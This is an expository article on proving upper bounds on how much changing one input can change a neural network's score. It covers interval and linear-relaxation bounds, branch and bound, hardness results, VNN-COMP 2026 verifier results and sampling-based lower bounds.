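# Certified bounds on how much changing one input can change a neural network's output

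## The quantity: the largest change one input can cause

A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" or "refuse", or photographs into "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers first compute a real number, the score, and then turn it into a class. A certified bound on single-input sensitivity is a proven upper limit on how much that score can change when one input changes, such as one pixel of the photograph or the applicant's age. The subject belongs to neural network verification, a branch of computer science that proves what a trained network can and cannot output. Its most-studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the output. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the usual reasons why robustness matters. A little vandalism can make a vehicle's camera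 system miss a stop sign, and a minor change to a piece of malware should not get it past the detector.

It isn't feasible to find the largest change by trying every input. Even if only one pixel of a small image changes, the several hundred others can hold any values, and the effect of the change may depend on them. Instead, one can prove an upper limit, usually by dividing the space of inputs into regions and bounding the score over each, or look for large changes by random sampling and search. The true maximum lies between the two results.

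### From inputs to a score

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In Albarghouthi's smallest example, one unit computes 2x + 1 and the next applies the ReLU, so the whole network computes max(0, 2x + 1).

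Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs. A network with ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means the input space is divided into regions and the score is a weighted sum with different weights in each. An input can therefore affect the score greatly in one region and not at all in another, which is the main reason the subject is hard.

With two classes, the classifier assigns one class if the score is above a decision threshold, often 0, and the other if it is below. With more classes, the network computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, reduce this case to a single number by subtracting from a class's score the highest score of any other class. This difference, called a margin, is positive exactly when the class has the highest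 score, so 0 is again the threshold. A network's raw scores are called logits, and the corresponding number in a Gaussian process classifier, a different kind of statistical model, is called the latent function. Many classifiers then convert scores into probabilities. This never changes which class ranks first, but it compresses large differences in score into tiny differences in probability near 0 and 1, so bounds on sensitivity usually concern the score.

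### One input, from anywhere or from one point

Take a score f that depends on inputs x_1, …, x_d, each ranging over an interval. The allowed inputs form a box, D. A single-input change replaces the value of one coordinate and leaves the others alone; the input from which it starts is the base point. The largest effect that input i can have is

S_i = max |f(x) − f(x′)|, over all x and x′ in D that differ only in coordinate i.

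Coordinate i can move any distance within its interval. The other coordinates must be the same at both points, but they can take any values the box allows. The maximum is a global quantity because it is taken over all these combinations, including the one where changing input i has the largest effect.

The quantity S_i, the largest change in the score that input i alone can cause, predates neural network verification. Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012) use it as a sensitivity index, called the "McDiarmid subdiameter", in *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions*. The name comes from McDiarmid's inequality in probability theory, which states that if the inputs are independent random variables, the probability that the score exceeds its mean by r or more is at most exp(−2r²/(S_1² + … + S_d²)). *Building a Framework for Predictive Science*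 (2012) applies the same idea to the certification of engineered systems, using S_i to measure how much uncertainty each parameter contributes.

For example, let f(x) = 1.2x_1 + 0.9x_2 + 0.5x_3, with every input between 0 and 1. If two points differ only in x_1, the second and third terms cancel, and the outputs differ by 1.2(x_1 − x_1′), whose absolute value is at most 1.2. So S_1 = 1.2, and by the same argument S_2 = 0.9 and S_3 = 0.5. For any linear score, S_i is the absolute value of input i's weight times the length of that input's range.

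The local version fixes the base point x and maximises only over the new value of coordinate i. For the linear score, the first input can move by at most half its range from x_1 = 0.5, so its local value is 0.6. From x_1 = 0 it can move across its full range, so its local value is 1.2. S_i is the largest local value over all base points. We can also limit the change in the coordinate to at most δ. The first input can then change the linear score by at most 1.2δ, which is 0.12 when δ is 0.1.

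With a ReLU, an input's local value can be 0 even when its global value is not. Let g(x) = max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1), again with both inputs between 0 and 1. When x_2 = 0, the sum inside is never above 0, so g stays at 0 for every x_1, and the local value for x_1 is 0. When x_2 = 1, g equals x_1, so moving x_1 from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1. The global value S_1 is therefore 1, but an auditor who tested only cases with x_2 = 0 would conclude that x_1 has no effect.

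Most verification papers state yes-or-no conditions and let every input change a little, whereas S_i lets one input change a lot. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses definitions in which a network is locally robust at a reference input if every input within a given distance of it gets the same class. The network is globally robust if the outputs for any two inputs in the box within a given distance of each other differ by no more than a stated amount. The local condition has one unknown point, but the global condition has two, so a verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once. The paper describes global problems as much less explored than local ones. S_i also involves two runs, but the two points agree in all coordinates but one, so there are d + 1 unknown numbers instead of the 2d in the general global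 problem.

### Inputs nobody has seen yet

A local result holds only for the base point where it was computed, and next week's loan application is a different base point. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen explain why computing many local results does not solve this. The input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover, robustness in the checked neighbourhoods does not imply robustness elsewhere, and each check takes too long for a very large number of them to be practical. The global quantity avoids the problem because its maximum runs over every base point in D. If an applicant's score is more than S_i above the threshold, no change to input i can bring it below the threshold, even if the applicant was unknown at the time of the proof.

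A global robustness guarantee needs some condition like "more than S_i above" to exclude inputs too close to a decision boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that no model except a degenerate one can be locally robust at every point, since some points always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen consider only inputs that the network classifies with at least a certain margin, and they compute the smallest margin at which a given perturbation never changes the class.

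That smallest margin can be well below S_i, which is a fair objection to using S_i for classifiers. If the largest possible change moves a score from 5 to 8 and the threshold is 0, no decision changes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen make a similar objection to earlier verifiers that measured the largest difference in outputs. Their quantity gives a tighter guarantee for one particular threshold, but S_i does not depend on where the threshold lies and can be added across inputs.

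Another drawback of both quantities is that they cover the whole box, which includes images of pure noise and loan applicants aged 19 with thirty years in their current job. The worst pair may therefore not resemble any real input. Excluding such cases would require a formal description of the meaningful inputs, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that generally none exists. A bound over the whole box still holds for real inputs, but it may be larger than necessary.

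### Changing several inputs

Changing n inputs moves any score by at most the sum of the n largest S_i. To prove this, let x and x′ be two points of the box that differ in n coordinates. We can go from x to x′ through points z_0 = x, z_1, …, z_n = x′, changing one coordinate at each step. The total change f(x′) − f(x) is the sum of the n differences f(z_k) − f(z_{k−1}). Each difference is the effect of changing one input inside the box, so its size is at most the S_i of the coordinate changed at that step. The size of the total change is therefore at most the sum of those n values, which is at most the sum of the n largest. Sullivan and colleagues use the same step-by-step argument to turn limits on the slope in each coordinate into a limit on the whole function.

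Suppose the score in the linear example must move by 2.3 to go from a confident "refuse" to a confident "grant". The two largest values sum to 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, so changing any two inputs is not enough, whatever the starting point. All three values sum to 2.6, so changing three inputs might be enough. In this example, changing them from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) is enough.

The sum is exact for a linear score, but in general it is only an upper bound. The ReLU score g has S_1 = S_2 = 1, so the sum for changing both inputs is 2. But g always stays between 0 and 1, and its largest possible change is 1.

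The rule also fails with local values. At the point (0, 0), changing either input of g alone has no effect, so both local values are 0, but changing both raises the score from 0 to 1. The first change moves the base point, and only a global value still applies there. The rule also requires every intermediate point to be an allowed input. This is always true in a box, but not when a category is encoded as several 0-or-1 inputs, exactly one of which equals 1, because switching categories one input at a time passes through an invalid combination. One then either treats the category as a single input or computes the S_i over the full box, including invalid combinations.

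### Proof from above, search from below

For a linear score, S_i follows directly from the weights. For a network, the exact maximum is usually too hard to compute, so people use two substitutes.

A certified upper bound is a number proved to be at least S_i. Typically, a program computes it by carrying ranges of values through the layers, splitting the box into smaller cells where the ranges are too wide. An empirical lower bound is the largest change found by sampling or search. S_i cannot be smaller than this bound, because a real pair of inputs produced that change. The gap is the difference between the two bounds.

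Suppose the score must move by T. If the certified bound is below T, no change to that input can move the score that far, from any base point. If the empirical bound reaches T, there is a concrete pair of inputs that anyone can run through the classifier to check. If T lies between the two bounds, we don't know whether such a change exists, because the certified bound may be loose or the search may have missed a larger change.

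Correct bounds can still be too loose to prove a true guarantee. Suppose a method certifies 1.4 and 1.0 for the first two inputs of the linear score, where the true values are 1.2 and 0.9. The certified bounds sum to 2.4, so they cannot rule out a change of 2.3 from these two inputs, even though such a change is impossible. Empirical lower bounds cannot be added to obtain a lower bound for changing both inputs. Search on g would find a change of 1 for each input separately, but no change to both produces 2.

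Measured gaps vary widely. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, certified a bound of 0.220 on a small problem where brute-force search reached 0.144. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report an average gap of 1.9 for their minimal margin after three hours of computation, against 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier. In one of their cases, the perturbation blackens a 3-by-3 square at the centre of a handwritten digit, and the goal is to find the margin above which a "2" can never turn into a "3". Their verifier closed the gap in this case, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6 and sampling reached only about a third of the true value.

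### The worst case and the average

People who ask which inputs matter to a model are likely to encounter a different quantity first, the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and is computed by a popular family of explanation tools. It is defined for one particular input, such as one applicant. We fix some of the applicant's attributes, draw the rest from the data, and average the score. The contribution of attribute i is the change in that average when i is also fixed. The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of this contribution over every possible set of other fixed attributes.

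For a linear score, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If an applicant has x_1 = 0.5 and the population average is also 0.5, the Shapley value of x_1 is 0, even though x_1 has the largest weight in the example. S_1 is still 1.2, and changing x_1 could move this applicant's score by 0.6. The Shapley value of input i is an average of single-input changes, none of which can exceed S_i, so it cannot exceed S_i in size either. A certified upper bound on S_i therefore also limits the Shapley value of input i for everyone in the domain, but a small Shapley value puts no limit on S_i.

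The mismatch also occurs with classifiers that aren't based on linear scores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that there are classifiers in which an input relevant to the prediction has a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant input has a nonzero value. According to *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), an input is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose change flips the prediction, and Shapley values are unrelated to the flips that change the fewest inputs. These are existence results, so they don't establish how often a trained model behaves this way.

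Averages can be given certified bounds too. The number of sets to average over doubles with each additional input, so *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) splits the collection into sets that include a chosen input and sets that leave it out. It bounds the contribution over each part, multiplies by the part's total weight, which it computes with a closed formula, and splits again until the bounds are tight enough. On tabular data, with networks of one to three hidden layers and 8 to 64 units in each, this gave exact values for up to 25 inputs, at a median of 316 seconds. With 60 inputs, it took 13 seconds to bound the values to within 10% of the network's output. Plain enumeration ran out of memory beyond 20 inputs. However, the method failed on three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 inputs, so the input count is a poor guide to difficulty. On a problem with 22 inputs, run time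 grew only in proportion to network size, up to a single hidden layer of 32,768 units. For a small image network, the method found exact values in 34 seconds after grouping the 784 pixels into an 8-by-8 grid of blocks.

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation method closer to S_i. For a given image, the method computes a certified upper bound on how far any other class's score can rise above the predicted class's when every pixel can change by a limited amount. It then recomputes the bound with one group of pixels held fixed, and the drop in the bound is that group's importance. This measure is worst-case but local, and it captures interactions that changing a single input misses. At the point (0, 0), for example, changing either input alone leaves the score g unchanged, but changing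 both can move it by 1, so holding either one fixed reduces the largest possible change from 1 to 0.

Tighter bounds gave better explanations. On handwritten digits, the average bound fell from 4.58 with the crudest method to 1.55 with the best combination, and a standard measure of the explanation's faithfulness to the model rose from 0.222 to 0.428. The bounds are certified for the networks that Fel and colleagues trained on digits and small colour images. For VGG-16, a much larger network for full-size photographs, they estimated the ranges at a late layer by sampling, so the bounds are not certified. Even on the small networks, the ranking of the pixels is not certified, because a pixel's importance is the difference between two upper bounds, and either may be loose.

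## How a network is bounded over a region, and why splitting the region helps

To prove a limit on S_i, a verifier must account for every point of a region at once, so it runs the network on ranges instead of single numbers. The resulting range certainly contains the score but may be much wider than necessary, and most of the techniques below aim to narrow it.

### Interval bounds

An interval bound starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes z = w_1y_1 + … + w_my_m + b, and each y_j lies between l_j and u_j. Then z is largest when y_j equals u_j wherever the weight w_j is positive and l_j wherever it is negative, and smallest when these choices are reversed. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if z lies between l and u, then ReLU(z) lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The next layer uses these ranges as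 its input ranges, and the last layer gives a range for the score. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The same method works with activation functions other than ReLU. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses it for networks whose units apply polynomials, and only the step that passes bounds through the nonlinear function differs.

The range computed for a single unit is exact if the unit's inputs can vary independently. In a network they usually can't, because the units in a layer share the same inputs. A simple example is x − x, with x between 0 and 1. The true value is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1], because it allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0.

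### A worked example

The same thing happens in a network with two inputs and two units. Let

f(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) − ReLU(x_1 − x_2),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. How far can changing x_1 alone move the score?

This network is small enough to solve by hand. Moving x_1 from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 when x_2 = 1, where the score equals x_1, and lowers it by 1 when x_2 = 0, where the score equals −x_1. When x_2 = 1/2, both units compute ReLU(x_1 − 1/2), so they cancel and x_1 has no effect. For x_2 between 1/2 and 1, the score starts to rise at x_1 = 1 − x_2 and stops at x_1 = x_2, where the second unit begins to cancel the first, for a total rise of 2x_2 − 1. By symmetry, the largest change for a given x_2 is |2x_2 − 1|, so the global maximum S_1 is 1.

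Interval bounds over the whole square are much looser. Both x_1 + x_2 − 1 and x_1 − x_2 range from −1 to 1, so each unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the score lies in [−1, 1]. The change is therefore at most 2.

We can tighten the bound by cutting the range of x_2 into n equal slices. Changing x_1 doesn't change x_2, so the inputs before and after the change lie in the same slice, where x_2 is between a and a + 1/n. In that slice, the first unit's output is between 0 and a + 1/n, and the second's is between 0 and 1 − a. The score therefore lies between a − 1 and a + 1/n, a range of width 1 + 1/n for any a. The bound is 2 with one slice, 1.5 with two, 1.25 with four and 1.01 with a hundred, which is close to the true value of 1.

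In the middle slices, though, the bound is still near 1 while the true value is near 0, and further cuts along x_2 never fix this. Even at x_2 = 1/2 exactly, each unit ranges over [0, 1/2] as x_1 varies, and subtracting one range from the other gives [−1/2, 1/2]. If a network's only large-looking effects were of this kind, an input with no influence would get a certified bound near 1.

Cutting x_1 as well fixes this, because the two units can then no longer be far apart within one cell. The start and end of a change may now lie in different cells, so the verifier needs a bound for each pair of start and end cells in the same slice. If the score lies in [L, U] over one cell and in [L′, U′] over the other, a move between them changes the score by at most the larger of U′ − L and U − L′. With four slices in each direction, the cells in the top slice have the ranges [0, 1/4], [0, 1/2], [1/4,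 3/4] and [1/4, 1]. The worst pair in that slice gives a bound of exactly 1, and no pair in any other slice gives a larger one.

| Cuts | Certified bound on S_1 | Bound in the slice just above x_2 = 1/2 | True maximum in that slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_2 into 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| x_1 and x_2 into 4 each | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x_2 into 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| x_1 and x_2 into 10 each | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
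| x_2 into 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| x_1 and x_2 into 100 each | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Random sampling approaches the same value from below. If we draw x_2, the old x_1 and the new x_1 uniformly, the change comes within a small t of the maximum with probability 5t³/6, since each of the three numbers must land near an end of its range. A million samples typically reach about 0.99, and they get this close because only three numbers vary.

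### Two lines around each unit

Interval bounds give a range for a unit's output but not how that output depends on the inputs. A linear relaxation keeps part of that dependence by enclosing each unit's response between two linear functions. The final bounds on the score are then linear functions of the network's inputs.

Suppose z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u is at most 0, it is 0. Neither case needs any approximation. The difficult case is an unstable unit, for which l is negative and u is positive. Then

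αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph lies below it between those points. The lower line is valid because max(0, z) is at least 0 and at least z, so it is also at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses both the α = 0 and α = 1 lower lines. With the upper line, they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. But computing a bound from these triangles requires solving a linear program that covers the whole network.

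Faster verifiers pick one lower line per unit and work backwards from the score. To bound the score from above, they replace each unit with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. Repeating this substitution layer by layer leaves a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to find from the signs of its coefficients. As Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop*, every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a verifier can tune the α values by gradient steps and stop at any point. These computations run well on graphics processors, which is very important for scaling.

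In the worked example, both units have l = −1 and u = 1 over the whole square. With α = 1/2, the lines are

(x_1 + x_2 − 1)/2 ≤ ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) ≤ (x_1 + x_2)/2,

(x_1 − x_2)/2 ≤ ReLU(x_1 − x_2) ≤ (x_1 − x_2 + 1)/2.

Subtracting the second unit from the first gives x_2 − 1 ≤ f ≤ x_2. Because x_2 is the same before and after the change, the score can move by at most x_2 − (x_2 − 1) = 1, which is the exact answer, found without splitting the region. The improvement comes from keeping the bounds as formulas in x_2 until after subtracting the lower from the upper. Converting them to numbers first would give the range [−1, 1], the same as the interval bound.

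The relaxation still overestimates away from the edges. For one fixed x_2, with the upper and lower lines of each unit parallel, it bounds the change by |2x_2 − 1| + 2x_2(1 − x_2). The second term is the overestimate, which is zero at x_2 = 0 and x_2 = 1 and largest at x_2 = 1/2. There the relaxation gives 1/2, the interval bound gives 1, and the true change is 0. The two units compute the same number at x_2 = 1/2, but each has its own band of height 1/4 between its two lines, and the calculation allows one unit to be at the top of its band while the other is at the bottom. The interval bound overestimates for the same reason, but the relaxation's error is limited to the combined height of the bands.

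### Why smaller regions give tighter bounds

Cutting the region shrinks the range of z, which shrinks the bands. Anderson and colleagues prove that this works for the triangle relaxation. The largest of the bounds over the parts is always a valid bound for the whole, because the point where the score is highest must lie in one of the parts. Cutting also never makes the bound worse. The upper line over a shorter range of z joins two points of the ReLU's graph that lie closer together, so it runs below the old line.

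Their third result is that, for a network with one hidden layer, the error is at most a constant times the diameter of the largest part (the greatest distance between two of its points). If the same constant works for all parts, the error goes to 0 at least as fast as this diameter does. This also explains the trouble in the worked example, where a slice of x_2, however thin, still has length 1 in the x_1 direction, so its diameter never drops below 1.

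*Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), a longer version of the work, shows that a finite number of well-placed cuts can remove the error completely, even if the parts aren't small. The cuts have to follow the lines along which units switch on and off. In the worked example these are x_1 + x_2 = 1 and x_1 = x_2, the two diagonals of the square, which divide it into four triangles. The score in these triangles equals 0, x_1 + x_2 − 1, x_2 − x_1 and 2x_2 − 1. Every unit is linear within each triangle, so the relaxation is exact.

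A network with many units has far too many such lines to cut along all of them, so one has to choose. The 2021 paper proves that even finding the best way to cut a region in two is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Practical verifiers therefore rely on rules of thumb for where to cut.

### Branch and bound

Cutting every part equally finely wastes effort on regions where the bound is already low enough. Branch and bound cuts only where it has to. To compute S_i to within a chosen tolerance, it runs as follows:

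1. Start with one box that holds a range for the old value of input i, a range for its new value, and a range for each other input. Compute an upper bound on the change over this box.
2. Run the network on some actual pairs from the box and record the largest change seen. This is the lower bound.
3. Take the box with the highest upper bound. If that bound exceeds the lower bound by no more than the tolerance, stop.
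4. Otherwise, split the box in two, compute an upper bound for each half, and try some new pairs to raise the lower bound.
5. Discard every box whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound, and return to step 3.

The true maximum always lies between the two bounds, so we can stop the program at any time and still have a valid result. More commonly, the program only checks whether the change can exceed some threshold T. It discards each box whose upper bound is at most T, and stops early if it finds a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than T.

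In the worked example, the pair (0, 1) and (1, 1) immediately sets the lower bound to 1. If the program then splits only x_2 into n slices and uses interval bounds, it can never discard a slice, because every slice has an upper bound of 1 + 1/n, which is always above 1. If it also splits x_1, it can discard the middle of the square. With ten slices each way, the slice between 0.5 and 0.6 has an upper bound of only 0.4.

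A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Branch and bound is sound whenever the bounding method is, but its completeness depends on the kind of split.

### Which input to cut

The simplest splitting rule is to halve the longest side of the box. This takes almost no computation and guarantees that the diameter shrinks, but it doesn't account for how much the network depends on each input. If only three of a thousand inputs matter, most of the cuts would do little to tighten the bounds.

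A better rule multiplies the width of each side by a limit on the score's slope in that direction and cuts the side with the largest product. The slope limits take almost no extra computation, since the linear relaxation has already produced a coefficient for each input. In the worked example, the slope in x_1 lies between −1 and 1, and the slope in x_2 lies between 0 and 2. On the full square the products are 1 and 2, so this rule cuts x_2 first, while under the longest-side rule the two sides tie. After that cut the products are equal, and the longest-side rule would cut x_1.

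Akinwande and colleagues also describe rules that need more computation, mainly for choosing which unit to split. One computes a quick score for every candidate, keeps the best few, and bounds both halves for each before choosing. The extra bounding is worthwhile when a bad split would double the remaining work for little gain. A version with a short list is the default in α,β-CROWN, the strongest general verifier at present.

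### Splitting on the state of a unit

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) demonstrates a weakness of cuts parallel to the axes with another tiny network. For x and y between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) equals the larger of x and y, so it never exceeds 1. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 2, and linear relaxation gives 3/2. Cutting the range of x or y brings the relaxation's bound closer to 1, but y − x can still be positive or negative in any box around the corner (1, 1), however small, so the bound stays slightly above 1. Finitely many of these cuts can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 1.01, but not that it never exceeds 1.

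A verifier can instead split on the state of a unit. In one subproblem the unit's z is at least 0 and the ReLU outputs z, and in the other z is at most 0 and the ReLU outputs 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so that unit contributes no further error. A ReLU network has finitely many units, so a verifier that keeps splitting on them eventually reaches subproblems in which the whole network is linear. It can solve those exactly, which makes the method complete. For the network above, one split on the sign of y − x is enough.

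Such a half is no longer a box, because its boundary can run at any angle. A plain relaxation bounds each unit separately and can't use a condition like z ≥ 0 inside the network. α,β-CROWN uses the condition by introducing a multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever z ≥ 0, f is at most f + βz, so an upper bound on f + βz over the original box is also an upper bound on f in that half. The program tunes β along with the α values to make the bound as low as possible.

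Hjort and Rezine instead cut the input space along the slanted line where a unit switches. They compared their tool, DCut, with ReluVal, an established verifier that cuts parallel to the axes, on ACAS Xu, a set of networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. DCut needed fewer parts in 93.5% of the cases, such as 64 against 33,000 in one and 17,532 against 621,592 in another. But it was faster in only 11.6% of the cases, because it has to solve small linear programs to describe each slanted part. ReluVal's cuts take less computation, so with only five inputs it can make many of them.

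Splitting on units becomes more useful in larger networks. PyRAT's developers, at the French research institute CEA-List, state in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that their verifier splits on the inputs for small networks and on the units for larger ReLU networks. This describes their practice and is not a measured comparison, but the choice makes sense because halving the range of one pixel among 3,072 leaves the region almost as large as before, while fixing an influential unit can tighten the bound at once.

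Splitting on units can also create exponentially many subproblems. Albool and Shoukry note that splitting every unit of a 400-unit network could create 2^400. Their program scores each input and unit by how much splitting it should narrow the gap between the bounds. If an input scores highest, the program halves that input's range. If units score higher, it narrows the ranges of several units together, in a way that creates at most 2p + 1 subproblems for p units, whereas splitting each unit into three would create 3^p.

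Splitting can also help at places between the inputs and the units. Akinwande and colleagues verify networks that steer a physical system over many time steps. They compared splitting only the starting state with also splitting the states at later steps, using 96 parts in each case. Splitting the later states too made the final regions 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller by volume on two benchmarks, but took 15 to 25% more time.

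For single-input changes, the case for splitting the input depends strongly on whether the question is local or global. When the base point is fixed, only the new value of input i varies, so the region is a line segment. Splitting it into k pieces requires computing k bounds however many other inputs the network has, which makes splitting the input clearly attractive. For the global S_i, every other input varies too, so the region is no longer a line segment.

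### How the cost grows

Cutting each of d inputs into k slices makes k^d cells. With five inputs and ten slices each, that is 100,000 cells, which a computer can handle easily. S_i has d + 1 unknowns, so the same slicing gives 10^6 pairs of cells. For an image of 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range would make about 10^236 cells. If the error is proportional to the diameter of the cells, halving the error by uniform cutting takes 2^d times as many cells.

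Branch and bound avoids most of these cells in favourable cases, but exact verification of ReLU networks has been known to be NP-hard since 2017, so no method can be efficient on every network unless P = NP. Computing S_i is at least as hard as finding a network's maximum over a box. For any network g, interval bounds can supply a positive number M that g never exceeds on the box. If we add an input s between 0 and 1 and define the score as ReLU(g(x) + M(s − 1)), the score is 0 at s = 0 and ReLU(g(x)) at s = 1. The largest change that s can cause is therefore the maximum of g over the box, if that maximum is positive.

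NP-hardness does not rule out an algorithm that is fast for networks with few inputs. Such an algorithm's running time would be a factor that depends only on the number of inputs, d, multiplied by a power of the network's size that is the same for every d. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists, even for deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can ever output a positive number. This problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d, which is the counterpart of NP-hardness for questions of this kind. With ℓ layers (counting the output layer) it is W[ℓ−1]-hard, which places deeper networks at higher levels of the same hierarchy.

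A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. Going through all of them finds the maximum. For one hidden layer of 100 units, that means roughly 10^10 regions with five inputs and 10^20 with ten. Froese and colleagues show that this method's running time is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed assumption about how hard logical puzzles are. In the worst case, finding the maximum to within any constant factor is equally hard. If depth is allowed to grow, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

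Finding a network's steepest slope exactly can be hard even without cancellation between units, the source of the trouble in the worked example. Networks without cancellation are convex in their inputs, which makes some questions easier. Froese and colleagues show how to compute, in polynomial time, a Lipschitz constant for these networks that equals the steepest slope in any single input. But if all inputs may change together and distance is Euclidean, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that finding the steepest slope exactly is still W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. For any fixed number of inputs, it takes polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with that number.

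All of these theorems are about worst cases, and the networks in their proofs encode hard combinatorial problems. A trained network may be much easier to verify, so it takes experiments to find out what verifiers can do.

### What general verifiers handle in 2026

The yearly competition VNN-COMP is the best evidence on this, because the organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost with fixed time limits. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track with either a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, which a small team built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools all combine linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

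| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 of 32 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
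| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| Image classifier, VGG-16 | 1–150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The time limit for each ACAS Xu question was 116 seconds. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and some never finished.

A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but only 80% of those about image networks a fortieth of its size. This is partly because the people who set the CIFAR-100 questions removed those that a basic relaxation could already prove, while the VGG-16 questions include some in which only one pixel changes. Another set of 60 questions included 36 that had taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds or were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds. The best tool in the competition settled 38 of the 60.

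These successes do not carry over directly to S_i. The questions about large image networks are local, each concerning one given photograph. Only the controller certificates and the lattice networks cover a network's entire input domain, and they have two to six inputs. A global bound for an image classifier would have to let every pixel range from black to white, and no benchmark in the competition does this. S_i also requires comparing two runs of the same network, which the standard file format could not express until version 2.0, introduced this year for the 2026 competition.

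Calling a bound "certified" also assumes that the program computing it is correct. The competition's organisers counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Tools must supply any counterexample they report so that it can be checked, but they do not yet have to output proofs that another program could check. A false proof is therefore discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. That benchmark could hardly expose a false proof, because its creators had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

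## What random sampling and search can show

Sampling only requires running the classifier, so unlike verification it works on models of any size. It gives a lower bound on S_i and a statistical statement about the changes that the sample missed.

### What a million samples prove

To sample the effect of input i, we draw a base point at random from the box, draw a new value for coordinate i, and record how much the score changes. We repeat this N times independently. The largest change recorded, m, is the empirical lower bound on S_i.

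Random sampling also bounds how common larger changes are. If m is the largest output change found in N samples, then with confidence 1 − d, the probability that a new sample from the same procedure exceeds m is at most ln(1/d)/N. For a million samples and 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so this probability is at most about 3 in a million.

To prove this, choose a share q and a size t such that exactly a share q of all changes are t or larger. If any sample is t or larger, then m is at least t, so at most a share q of the changes exceeds m. The claim can therefore fail only if all N samples are smaller than t. Each sample is smaller than t with probability 1 − q, so all N are with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). Setting e^(−qN) equal to d gives q = ln(1/d)/N. If many changes have exactly the same size, there may be no such t, but a slightly more careful choice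 of t gives the same result.

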